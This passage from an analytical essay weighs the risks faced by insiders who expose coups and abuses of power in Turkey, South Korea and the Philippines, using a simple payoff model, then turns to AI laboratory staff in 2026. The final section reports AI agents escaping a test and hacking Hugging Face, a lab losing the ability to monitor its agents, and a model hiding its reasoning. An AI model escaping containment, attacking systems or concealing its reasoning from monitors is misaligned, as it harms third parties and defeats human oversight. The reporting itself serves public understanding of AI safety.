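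Parliament has done little to settle the matter. The ruling party's members of the commission rejected the idea that the coup was scripted and accused the CHP's leader of repeating the Gülen movement's talking points. The CHP's addendum, *15 Temmuz Darbe Girişimi Araştırma Komisyonu Nihai Raporuna Yapılan Müdahaleye Karşılık Olarak*, complains that they inserted the accusation after the opposition had submitted its dissent. The commission released a draft report in 2017 but has not published the final version. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Lawmaker asks why Turkish Parliament withheld report on 2016 coup attempt* adds that the commission rejected requests to summon Erdoğan, Akar and Fidan. The Stockholm Center has links to the Gülen movement, but this article relays questions from a member of parliament from a pro-Kurdish party.

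### A suspect on the winning side

MİT called O.K. the day after his report and offered to "host" him for a couple of days. Half an hour later a group came to collect him. The government then expelled him from the army by emergency decree. A second decree restored him to his post, and he later joined MİT's staff. According to Uludağ, the job was meant to protect and reward him.

It is unclear whether the officials who expelled him knew what he had done. His record made him look like a conspirator, since he had spent years in Gülen's network and a leader of the plot had trusted him with a part in it. Ties to Gülen had once been unremarkable. The CHP's addendum collects speeches in which ruling-party politicians praised him, including one from 2012 in which Erdoğan, then prime minister, wished for an end to the longing of those living abroad. After the coup, prosecutors charged tens of thousands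 of people over their connections to the movement.

O.K. knew about the plot because Aldemir believed he was a loyal member. That belief made O.K.'s evidence valuable, but it also incriminated him. An outsider who had overheard Aldemir in the car would not have had to explain why Aldemir trusted him. Ercole's hospital witnesses face a milder form of the same problem.

O.K.'s post at MİT protected him but also kept him quiet. Alpaslan Karabay, the prosecutor who investigated O.K.'s base, wanted him as a witness and asked the agency for permission. He got no reply, and sent the court a 2,489-page indictment of 155 suspects without testimony from the man who had reported them. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Recently revealed testimony shows MİT informed about coup 7 hours beforehand*, which summarises Cumhuriyet's reporting, prosecutors left O.K.'s August 2016 account out of some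 30 indictments. If O.K. told the truth, his evidence would embarrass Fidan, who ran MİT. Journalists could not easily pursue the matter either. When the account became public in May 2017, ten of Cumhuriyet's staff had been in prison for more than 200 days.

The Ankara prosecutors took two years to decide whether to charge O.K. with membership of Gülen's organisation and an attempt to change the constitutional order. In 2018 they dropped the case, citing a lack of evidence that he had joined the coup or belonged to the organisation. Cumhuriyet points out that their decision mentioned neither his visit to MİT to raise the alarm nor his admitted past in the movement. The public still knows him only by his initials, which protects him from revenge but rules out public vindication.

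In the payoff formula, V was negative for O.K. at first, although the state survived with his help. A negative V alone can silence an insider. If V in the worked example were −5 rather than 10, an insider facing only the milder retaliation (L = 30) would keep quiet unless C, the cost of complicity, rose from 5 to about 17.6. C was surely far higher for O.K. If he had flown, or merely claimed to be ill and gone home, he could have expected to join the 155 suspects from his base. Losing his commission for a time was a much smaller loss, though he could not have known in the taxi that it would be temporary.

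## South Korea 2024: officials who testified against a sitting president

Hong Jang-won, first deputy director of South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS), and Kwak Jong-geun, the general who commanded the army's special forces, spoke only after President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law had visibly failed. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament made him lift it the next day. Hong accused Yoon on 6 December. Kwak accused the defence minister the same day and Yoon himself on 10 December. Yoon still held office, so they were taking a risk, but a smaller one than Major O.K., who warned the Turkish authorities hours before the coup there began.

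### Six hours of martial law

Yoon was a conservative, and the opposition Democratic Party held a majority in parliament, the National Assembly. Its lawmakers had cut his budget and moved to impeach several officials. At 22:27 on 3 December he announced emergency martial law on television. The general he put in charge banned political activity by decree, and police shut lawmakers out of the National Assembly.

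Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all lawmakers demands it, so Yoon had to prevent a vote to keep it in force. Special forces soldiers broke windows to enter the National Assembly building and shut off its power, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). But 190 of the 300 lawmakers got inside, and at about 01:00 all of them voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 04:30.

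Prosecutors accused Yoon of ordering politicians arrested and lawmakers removed from the chamber before they could vote. Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* lists the speaker of parliament and the leaders of both main parties, including Yoon's own, among those he allegedly wanted arrested. The judges who first tried his prime minister, Han Duck-soo, called the episode a self-coup.

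### What Hong and Kwak disclosed

Yoon telephoned Hong at about 22:53, less than half an hour after the broadcast. According to Herald Business' *Special prosecutor moves to indict ex-NIS deputy chief Hong Jang-won*, he told Hong to "round them all up" and to support the Defense Counterintelligence Command, a military security agency, with money and staff. Hong said Yeo In-hyung, who ran that agency, then read him the names of people to arrest. Hong also said he raised the matter around midnight with the NIS director, Cho Tae-yong, who put off discussing it until morning.

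Hong said Cho told him on 5 December that Yoon wanted him out. The next day Hong described the call to members of parliament's intelligence committee, who passed his account to reporters within hours. Like Schäfer after his quarrel with Best, Hong had already lost his job, so he could no longer keep it by staying silent.

Kwak also spoke on 6 December, to an opposition lawmaker and retired general who broadcast the interview on YouTube. He said that the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had ordered him to get lawmakers out of the chamber. On 9 December he gave prosecutors a written confession. The next day he told parliament's defence committee that Yoon had telephoned him with the same order while lawmakers were gathering to vote.

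Yoon's lawyers later used these stages to question Kwak's honesty. The delay could mean that he invented evidence to please the opposition, but it would also fit a general who found it easier to accuse a minister who had just resigned than a president still in office.

### The odds on 6 December

By 6 December everyone knew that the soldiers had obeyed parliament's vote, but Yoon remained commander-in-chief and could in principle have declared martial law again. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's party, called that day for his suspension. On 7 December most of the party's lawmakers walked out of an impeachment vote, which failed because too few members took part. A second motion passed on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and Yoon's powers went to the prime minister. Hong had spent eight days, and Kwak four, under a president they had publicly accused. Rodrigo Duterte's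 accusers in the Philippines spent much longer in that position.

The insider's rule suggests why the failed vote did not by itself make speaking safe. Suppose Yoon had a 10% chance of recovering and escaping all checks, and Kwak's evidence would cut this to 8%. Kwak's identity was public, so d is 1. If L is 1,000 and the other payoffs are those of the worked example, his reasons for silence total 81 and his reasons to speak, leaving aside complicity, total 11.2. He would speak only if C, the cost of complicity, were above about 78, rather than the 5 assumed earlier.

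C could plausibly have been that high for Kwak, because the whole country had watched his soldiers break into parliament and confessing offered him some hope of a lighter sentence. Hong had sent no troops, but he had already been dismissed, so he had little left to gain if Yoon survived, and he could expect suspicion for not helping with the arrests.

The officials' evidence came too late to stop the martial law of 3 December. It may still have helped to remove Yoon, because the impeachment motion passed with only four votes more than it needed. Nobody can show which lawmakers the evidence persuaded, since some lawmakers had seen the soldiers themselves and large crowds were demanding impeachment.

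### Why nobody warned parliament

No insider is publicly known to have disclosed the plan beforehand. Opposition politicians had said since August that Yoon might declare martial law, and his government had dismissed this as a conspiracy theory. Yoon told few civilians, and told them late. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports that he called in six ministers that night, then six more to reach a quorum for a cabinet meeting. He never notified the other seven. Hong apparently learned of the arrests only when Yoon called him.

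Kwak knew much earlier. He later testified that on 1 December he received orders to secure six sites, including parliament, the election commission and the Democratic Party's headquarters. According to 세계일보's *'계엄 가담' 軍지휘관들 중형… "특정 세력 위해 군사력 사용*, the judges who convicted him concluded that he had heard the purpose of martial law from Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun over several meals and had understood that it was unlawful.

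OhmyNews' *내란 2년 법정... "윤석열 반바지 입고 술 취해 계엄 모의 안 했다* reports a fellow defendant's lawyer's argument that nobody could have been plotting at one of those gatherings, in October 2024, because Yoon was drunk, in shorts and slippers, and Kwak was drunk too. The defence is weak, since a president can mean what he says when drunk. But the lawyer's account may help to explain the silence, because a general who reported such an evening would have had little evidence, and Yoon could have called it a joke.

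By 1 December Kwak had firmer evidence but few safe people to tell. His superior, the defence minister, was part of the plan, as was Yeo, who ran the agency responsible for catching disloyal officers. Under the criminal code, a conspirator who confessed before an insurrection began would receive a reduced sentence or none. But until Yoon acted, Kwak would have had to rely on officials who answered to Yoon to apply that rule.

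Kwak could have given parliament two days' warning. Lawmakers might then have gathered in the building in advance or published the list of sites, and Yoon might have dropped the plan. Yoon could also have denied everything and arrested Kwak. In his closing statement at his trial, Kwak said that seeing citizens resist had begun to awaken his conscience and that of his soldiers. By that account, he needed to see others refuse before he did, as Singh's theory of coups would predict.

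### How the courts weighed their evidence

The Constitutional Court, which decides whether to remove an impeached president, heard Hong and Kwak in early 2025. Yoon told the judges that the insurrection accusation was a plot that had begun with them on 6 December. On 4 April all eight judges voted to remove him.

Yoon stayed away from his criminal trial for three months but returned when Kwak was due to testify. *윤석열 ‘내란’ 인정, 곽종근·홍장원 증언이 결정적 역할···“대부분 진실에 가까워”*, in the Seoul newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, reports that his side attacked Kwak and Hong personally, and that the judges found parts of Kwak's testimony vague but the whole consistent, specific and mostly in line with other evidence. They did not trust Hong's account of the note on which he had written the names, because he kept changing his story of how he had made it. They did believe that Yeo had spoken to Hong about people to arrest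 and that Yoon had told Hong to round them up. It was sensible to believe Hong about the call while doubting his account of the note, because other witnesses and events supported the existence of an arrest plan.

On 19 February 2026 the judges sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He had argued that the opposition's budget cuts and impeachments justified martial law. Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) quotes their answer: "One cannot steal a candle simply because one intends to read the Bible." Prosecutors had sought the death penalty, but the judges chose a life sentence, partly because he seemed not to have planned carefully and had tried to limit the use of force.

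At the end of Yoon's appeal, prosecutors made the same demand again and he gave a 79-minute closing statement. The judges will rule on 26 January 2027. 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송* summarises his case: a blockade lasting less than a day could not have disabled parliament, soldiers and police used no violence against citizens or lawmakers, and he ordered none. The first point has some force as an argument about how serious the crime was, but the blockade was short because lawmakers got past it, and if Kwak is right, Yoon tried to stop them.

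Yoon has other convictions. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for obstructing his own arrest and related offences. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

Hong's clearest vindication came from the prosecution of his former director, Cho, who had denied that Yoon ordered any arrests. In May 2026 the trial court set aside Hong's testimony, as チョ (2026) reported in *被告人・尹錫悦の内乱罪認定の立役者・洪壮源氏、「内乱」被疑者として出頭*, and acquitted Cho of making a false statement. An appeal court reversed that acquittal. On 18 November the Supreme Court confirmed a sentence of two and a half years, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court finalizes 2 1/2-year prison term for ex-spy chief*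 (2026). However, every court acquitted Cho of dereliction of duty for allegedly failing to tell parliament promptly about the arrest order.

### Hong becomes a defendant

By then Hong was a defendant himself. Kwon Chang-young had been appointed special prosecutor to pursue what earlier inquiries had left unresolved. His team searched the NIS in April 2026 and questioned Hong in May. On 19 August Kwon charged Hong, Cho and two other former NIS officials with playing key roles in the insurrection. OhmyNews' *'정치인 체포 지시' 폭로했는데... 홍장원, 조태용과 함께 재판행* reports that Hong allegedly told staff to set up contacts with Yeo's agency and the police, and to send people to the police situation room.

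Hong denies the accusation. His lawyers point out that two internal records of the same meeting contradict each other, and ask why Yoon would have dismissed him at once if he had been carrying out Yoon's orders. The first argument seems stronger, because people at Hong's level did not attend the working meetings where staff discussed these matters. The dismissal shows that Yoon was dissatisfied with Hong, but Hong could have passed on some instructions before refusing others. The trial is pending.

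The list of planned arrests that Hong described included Lee Jae Myung, who won the presidential election of June 2025. Hong now faces prosecution under Lee's presidency. Kwon's willingness to charge him suggests that helping the winning side does not protect a witness from prosecution, which is good for the courts. It is less reassuring for future insiders, who can expect investigators to examine everything they did on the night as well as what they reported.

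### Kwak's nine years

The army suspended Kwak on 6 December 2024, and he spent time in custody before judges released him on bail. On 21 September 2026 a Seoul court convicted him and four other commanders of playing key roles in the insurrection. The sentences come from The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026):

| Commander | Post in December 2024 | Prosecutors sought | Sentence |
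|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Defense Counterintelligence Command | 30 years | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital Defense Command | 30 years | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Defense Intelligence Command | 20 years | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | 25 years | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-geun | Army Special Warfare Command | 20 years | 9 years |

Kwak was the only one of the five who did not deny criminal intent. The judges thought he had done the most to obstruct the vote but gave him the shortest sentence. According to OhmyNews' *징역 18년... 여인형만 유리한 사정 안 봐줬다*, the presiding judge cited his early confession, his consistent testimony and a legal provision that requires leniency for such help. That provision comes from the 2025 law under which the special prosecutor investigated, so it cannot have persuaded him to speak in December 2024. Lee, who also sent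 troops to parliament, got six years more. The difference is only a rough measure of how much confessing reduced Kwak's sentence, because the two men's conduct differed in other ways. The judges also revoked Kwak's bail and returned him to custody.

Some victims of the May 1980 crackdown in Gwangju, when soldiers enforcing an earlier martial law killed protesters, asked the court to be lenient with Kwak. OhmyNews' *잘못 인정하고 진실 밝혔다"... 5.18 피해자들, 곽종근 전 특전사령관 선처 호소* reports a plea from Hong Geum-suk, the only survivor of a minibus that special forces paratroopers fired on. She wrote that soldiers like Kwak could have prevented the tragedy. Gwangju city councillors added that too heavy a sentence would make future insiders less willing to tell the truth.

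Another verdict makes the councillors' worry look more serious. On 30 October a different panel of judges at the same Seoul court acquitted eight officers, two of whom had attended a meeting with plotters just before the declaration. SBS's *내란 특검, '계엄 출동'·'햄버거 회동' 군인 8명 무죄에 항소* reports that the judges found no proof that the officers meant to subvert the constitution, and that prosecutors have appealed. The comparison is imperfect because these officers ranked below Kwak and did less. Still, an officer deciding whether to confess could conclude that denial is safer, especially if she expects prosecutors to struggle to prove her intent.

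Kwak's case is not over either. When the commanders' appeal opened on 3 December 2026, prosecutors argued that all five sentences were too light.

### Institutions Yoon had no time to replace

Hong and Kwak could be vindicated because Yoon never gained control of the bodies that judged him. Voters had elected parliament separately, and his party held only 108 seats. Impeachment still required at least eight of its members to vote against him. Once they did, Yoon could no longer give orders to the army, the police or the prosecution service he had led before entering politics. His security guards blocked an attempt to arrest him on 3 January 2025, but investigators arrested him on 15 January, and prosecutors charged him eleven days later.

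Yoon's removal was less certain than the Constitutional Court's unanimous verdict suggests. In early December the court had only six of its nine judges, and removing a president takes six votes, so one dissenter could have returned Yoon to power. Han Duck-soo, the acting president, declined to fill the vacancies, and parliament impeached him too. His replacement appointed two judges on 31 December. The court also had a recent precedent, its removal of President Park Geun-hye in 2017.

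Yoon's martial law decree placed the media under military control, but it lapsed before the army could enforce it. Within days, reporters published Hong's account on the day he gave it, and Kwak's interview went straight to the public. If the soldiers had held parliament until morning, editors would have had to decide whether to defy the army, and Hong might have found nobody willing to print what Yoon had told him.

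The courts now face pressure from Yoon's opponents. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of Han Duck-soo's conviction, requiring strict proof that he intended to subvert the constitution at the time of each act. The next day the Democratic Party, now in government, began pushing to impeach the chief justice. Yoon, who has an obvious interest in discrediting his opponents, complained of this in his closing statement. But Hong's trial and Kwak's appeal may both end up before the Supreme Court too.

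## The Philippines 2016 to 2026: two men who accused President Duterte

Edgar Matobato spent almost six years under a president he had publicly accused, compared with Hong Jang-won's eight days. In September 2016, less than three months after Rodrigo Duterte became president, Matobato told the Philippine Senate that he had killed for a death squad on Duterte's orders. Early in 2017 Arturo Lascañas, a former policeman, told the Senate that the squad existed. Matobato and Lascañas are both alive. Duterte has been on trial at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague since 30 November 2026.

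Duterte won the presidency in an ordinary election, and the two men accused him of murder, not of seizing power. But like Putin's accusers, they were accusing the man who appointed the police chief and the justice secretary.

### A death squad on the city payroll

Duterte was mayor of Davao, a port city in the southern Philippines, for 22 years. Edgar Matobato described his part in the city's death squad to the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (*The making of Edgar Matobato*, 2025). The squad recruited him in the late 1980s from a militia that fought communist guerrillas. It first killed suspected thieves, rapists and kidnappers, and later killed political rivals and people he believed were innocent. The city listed him as an "Auxiliary Service Worker", and he kept the identity card. He told the Senate that he and a group of policemen had killed about 1,000 people between 1988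 and 2013, and that Duterte had shot one of the victims himself (Mateo, *Davao death squad hitman leaves Philippines using fake identity*, 2025).

People in Davao already knew about the killings. A human rights group documented more than 1,400 between 1998 and 2015. Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator who visited in 2007, reported that a death squad was at work. *Arroyo gov't would not confront Duterte over Davao killings* (2026) describes his testimony at Duterte's trial that the city's police chief looked puzzled and shook his head when asked about a death squad. The national government did not want to quarrel with Duterte, a powerful mayor, and officials who crossed him risked anything from dismissal to death. Alston had asked about 553 killings, which had led to almost no investigations and no prosecutions.

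Leila de Lima, who then chaired the national Commission on Human Rights, held hearings in Davao in 2009, where Duterte denied that any death squad existed. A Davao judge refused her team a warrant to search a quarry where they had begun to dig up bodies. Matobato later testified that Duterte had ordered her killed if she continued.

### Witness protection before and after an election

Matobato tried to leave the squad in 2013. In June 2014 policemen held him for a week and beat him to make him confess to murdering a businessman, a killing he believed the squad had carried out. After his release he fled Davao and wrote to de Lima, by then the justice secretary, but got no reply. A regional office of the human rights commission said it could not protect him. Finally he went to the justice department in Manila and told the guard at the door that he belonged to the Davao Death Squad and wanted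 to surrender.

The department put him in a safe house under its witness protection programme that September. Its investigators corroborated his story of torture, and in 2015 they recommended charges against five Davao policemen. But the government ran the programme, and by April 2016 Duterte was likely to win the presidency. Matobato left witness protection on his lawyer's advice on 4 May, less than a week before the vote. If he had stayed, the department would still have had his address when Duterte took control of it.

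The outgoing president, Benigno Aquino, secretly sent his guards to hide Matobato and his wife. Before Duterte's inauguration, the guards took the couple to the offices of the Catholic bishops' conference, whose surprised staff found them a room in a church compound. Clergy then moved them from one building to another. Some priests objected to sheltering a confessed killer, and others supported Duterte's campaign against drugs. Former soldiers who had joined mutinies in 2003 and 2007 provided guards and safe houses, a doctor treated Matobato's injuries, and lawyers advised him without charge. This network had no legal powers but was independent of the president.

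De Lima, by then a senator, chaired the committee that heard Matobato in September 2016. Within days her colleagues removed her as chair. In February 2017 police arrested her on drug charges, and she spent more than six years in detention before the courts cleared her. She faced retaliation after helping an insider speak, even though she had far more public support than he did.

Prosecutors were no more likely to help. Duterte's first justice secretary, Vitaliano Aguirre, had been a lawyer for him and members of the squad, according to the ICC's list of alleged accomplices in Vera Files' *ICC judges commit Duterte to full trial*. The list also includes Ronald dela Rosa, Duterte's first national police chief. Karim Khan, the ICC prosecutor, later pointed out that the Philippine government had been unable to name any investigative step or prosecution over the Davao killings, according to Rappler,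 a Manila news site.

### The witness who first denied it

Lascañas had been Matobato's handler in the squad. When senators called him in 2016, he swore that the squad did not exist and disputed Matobato's account. Five months later he returned and said that his own testimony had been false.

Lascañas's reversal was still an issue in July 2026. It came up at the impeachment trial of Vice President Sara Duterte, the former president's daughter, because investigators had relied on an affidavit by him. Daily Tribune's *Sara Duterte impeachment trial* (2026) reports that they had compared it with other records but had never called him in to check it. One senator asked whether a man who kept changing his story was a liar. Panfilo Lacson, whose committee had heard Lascañas change his account, said it had recommended a heavier penalty for perjury instead of seeking perjury charges against him. A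 heavier penalty would deter false accusations, but it would also deter insiders who first lied out of fear from correcting themselves.

Lascañas's change from denial to confession counts in his favour. His denial in 2016 protected him and pleased the president, while his confession made him a suspect in several murders and drove him out of the country within weeks. Rappler also reported, in a series on his affidavit, that a senator and dela Rosa prepared witnesses in 2016 to deny everything. That would explain his denial, though the claim may depend on his own word. A grudge or a politician's promise could explain his confession. His agreement with Matobato is weaker support because he had heard Matobato's testimony before he gave his own.

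Lascañas fled in April 2017. In June a Davao judge ordered his arrest for attempted murder. *How Duterte despaired over Lascañas*, a Vera Files opinion column, connects the case with the killing of the broadcaster Jun Pala, which Lascañas had said Duterte ordered. A court has good reason to pursue a confessed killer, but the column criticizes this one for pursuing only him and ignoring the man he had accused. Other members of the squad could conclude that confessing would get them prosecuted.

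### Evidence for a court abroad

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when their own country will not. Duterte announced in March 2018 that the Philippines would leave the treaty that created the court. The withdrawal took effect a year later, but it did not protect him from charges over what had happened before. When Bensouda asked to open an investigation, she explained that the court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member, and that there is no time limit on prosecuting them (*Statement of the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda*, 2021).

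Lascañas made a deal with the ICC prosecutor's office on 11 November 2020, when Duterte had more than a year and a half left in power. The prosecutors promised not to use his confession as evidence against him, a narrow form of immunity, as a lawyer at the International Center for Transitional Justice explained in its *First in PH History*. Philippine prosecutors had promised him nothing. He says in *Lascañas says his testimony, evidence on drug war now with ICC* that he gave the court a recorded interview, a handwritten notebook and a 186-page affidavit. By recording him then, the prosecutors obtained evidence they would still have if he died or became too afraid to testify.

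In September 2021 the court's judges authorised an investigation of the national campaign against drugs. They included Davao because the killings there between 2011 and 2016 resembled the later ones, according to a report by the UP College of Law (2023). Two months later, Duterte's government asked the court to leave the matter to Philippine investigators, which delayed the inquiry until 2023.

### A new president was not enough

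The Philippine constitution allows a president one six-year term, and Duterte left office in June 2022. Ferdinand Marcos Jr succeeded him, with Duterte's daughter Sara as vice president, so the new government began in alliance with the accused's family. Marcos signed a letter saying his government would "not assist the ICC in any way, shape or form". Duterte's lawyer quoted the letter to the ICC judges as a broken promise (Kaufman 2026, *DUTERTE @ICC*).

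For more than two years Marcos broadly kept it, and Matobato stayed in hiding. He left the Philippines in 2024 on false papers, with his wife, two priests, and a reporter and a photographer from the *New York Times*. De Lima said that ICC prosecutors had wanted to reach him and that he was now under the court's protection. When the story came out in January 2025, the Marcos government responded by investigating how he had left and warning that passport fraud was a serious offence.

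By then the alliance had collapsed. In November 2024 Sara Duterte made remarks about Marcos that investigators treated as a threat of violence. ICC judges issued a warrant for her father on 7 March 2025. Four days later Philippine police arrested him at Manila airport as he arrived from Hong Kong, and a plane took him to The Hague that night (MindaNews, *Duterte’s trial at the ICC starts on November 30, 2026*, 2026).

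Duterte's lawyers say the feud led to his arrest. It probably does explain the timing, since the government that surrendered him had refused to cooperate a few months earlier. But the feud has no bearing on whether he ordered killings, and the judges who issued the warrant had no obligation to either family.

### What the trial has confirmed so far

In April 2026 the International Criminal Court confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity, covering murder and attempted murder, and sent Duterte to trial. The prosecutors list 49 incidents and 78 victims as examples, according to the court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026). Duterte, who is 81, has pleaded not guilty. AFP's *Victims killed 'in broad daylight': ex-UN official tells Duterte ICC trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers accept that killings took place but argue that they do not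 amount to crimes against humanity. By 4 December the judges had heard two witnesses, the journalist Maria Ressa and Alston, but not Matobato or Lascañas.

The court withholds the names of many witnesses, so it is hard to tell how much the two men contributed to the case. Daily Tribune's *ICC Prosecutors Seek Video Testimony Linking Duterte to Davao Death Squad* (2026) reports that prosecutors have relied on a former squad member who described cash rewards from Duterte and killers paid as "ghost employees" of the city. Matobato's public account of the city payroll is similar, but outsiders cannot judge whether the two accounts are independent.

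Duterte's lawyers have concentrated on such witnesses. Kaufman called them "vicious self-confessed murderers" whose credibility nobody had yet tested. His successor, Peter Haynes, wants the judges to exclude a former Davao policeman's recorded evidence unless the man, whose name is secret, testifies in person. The Daily Tribune's *Duterte lawyers seek exclusion of ex-Davao cop’s recorded testimony* (2026) reports that the prosecution's trial brief cites him more than any other witness. Haynes argues that the policeman's accounts of one incident in about 2013 differ on the year, the number of victims and who the killers were.

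Haynes also claims that Philippine officials offered witnesses money, jobs and immunity. HeadTopics' *Duterte defense accuses Philippines of offering money and immunity to ICC witnesses* includes his example of a man who refused to sign a ready-made affidavit because he considered it perjury. The claims are untested, but the worry behind them is reasonable. Accusing a ruler who has fallen is safe and may even be rewarded, so later accusations are weaker evidence. This objection is much weaker against Matobato and Lascañas, who spoke while Duterte was in power.

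Duterte himself has confirmed part of what they said. In October 2024 he told a Senate inquiry under oath that he had kept a death squad of "gangsters" in Davao. He called several former police chiefs its commanders but denied using the police to carry out orders to kill, according to The Filipino Times' *ICC Prosecutor* (2026). His testimony contradicted Lascañas's earlier sworn denial that the squad existed. Who belonged to it and who gave the orders remain in dispute.

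Even a conviction would vindicate Matobato only in part. The charges cover November 2011, when the Philippines joined the court, to March 2019, which includes only about the last two of the 25 years he described. Lascañas is still wanted in the Philippines. After Duterte's arrest, the Davao judge re-issued the old warrants against Lascañas. Vera Files' *The Duterte revenge has began*, another opinion column, describes this as an attempt to undermine the trial.

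### What a limited term is worth

Some of the retaliation counted in L, such as hiding or exile, lasts only as long as the accused stay in power. Suppose each year of their rule adds 5 to L for the insider in the worked example. She would speak if she expected them to rule for a six-year term, which makes L 30, but not if she expected 40 years, which makes it 200. The threshold is seven and a half years. If she could also rely on vindication worth 10 once they fell, the threshold would rise to almost ten years.

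These figures leave out the risk that the whistleblower is killed, a harm that is no smaller if the killer soon loses office. Duterte's limited term helped Matobato because priests and former mutineers kept him alive through it, and it helped Lascañas because he left the country in time. Both men also had to wait longer than the constitutional term limit suggested, since Duterte was arrested eight and a half years after Matobato testified. Marina Salye waited 20 years and died while Putin was still in power.

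Daily Tribune's *Prosecution* (2026) reports that prosecutors at the trial quoted Duterte as saying "I cannot be President forever" and predicting that people would make him answer for the dead. A ruler who expects to be held to account might treat his accusers more carefully, but he also has a strong reason never to leave office.

A foreign court does not remove that reason, because it has no police of its own. The ICC issued a warrant for Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and he still governs Russia. Dela Rosa went into hiding after a standoff with gunfire in the Senate building in May 2026, even though the Philippine government now wants to hand him over. The court also cannot try people for taking over a state in itself, so it could judge plotters only for atrocities such as mass killing. It can record evidence while the accused are in power and wait for a government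 willing to surrender them. If they could rule permanently, as Forethought fears AI might allow, no such government would come to power, and testimony like Lascañas's would stay unused in the court's files.

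## AI laboratory employees in 2026: who protects them, and who controls the protectors

Edgar Matobato left witness protection because the man he accused was about to take over the department that ran it. An engineer who exposes the leaders of a frontier AI laboratory in 2026 can turn to more protectors than Matobato could, including a state attorney general, several federal agencies, foreign regulators and the press. No laboratory employee is publicly known to have accused the company's leaders of planning to seize a state, so the closest evidence of how such an employee would fare comes from disputes over safety and military work.

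### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, a large group of the company's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that inquiry, and Balesni also worked on the incident. Wang had promoted "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development until safety research catches up.

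The dismissals grew out of a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it stronger but showed less of its reasoning. Reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works is one of safety researchers' best ways of catching misbehaviour. Balesni had been drafting a proposal for companies to preserve that written reasoning.

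*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by Hindustan Times, describes what followed. OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had set their messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's former chief scientist. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

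OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the note. OpenAI also said that the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It did not say what they had mishandled, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

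The researchers reply that OpenAI gave them no written explanation and told each something different. They say it objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and told Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to the company's safety committees, says that Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, that IT failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the last email within minutes. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection to Wang unexplained.

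Korbak thinks the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents, according to his post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's similar claim that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted by Common Dreams, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", but he was reacting to the first press report, before either side had published its case.

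The public evidence does not settle the matter. OpenAI can legitimately keep the design of its models secret, and a company has grounds to investigate staff who use disappearing messages to talk to a suspected leaker. But Korbak says such messages are an ordinary security precaution in Silicon Valley, and a company with proof of a leak could have put its reasons in writing.

The researchers' worst fear, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to get rid of METR, did not come true. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi objects that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. One assessor, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently,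 but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest.

An engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model might well think first of telling such an assessor, who would know how to check. After these dismissals she would have reason to hesitate, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. The phone checks also showed that OpenAI could look through private messages without police powers, which raises d in the insider's rule, the chance that the accused find out who spoke. Anthropic has a clearer rule for its staff, who are told to share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures. That exception would still have covered the subject of the leak that OpenAI suspected.

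### Shares and lifetime silence

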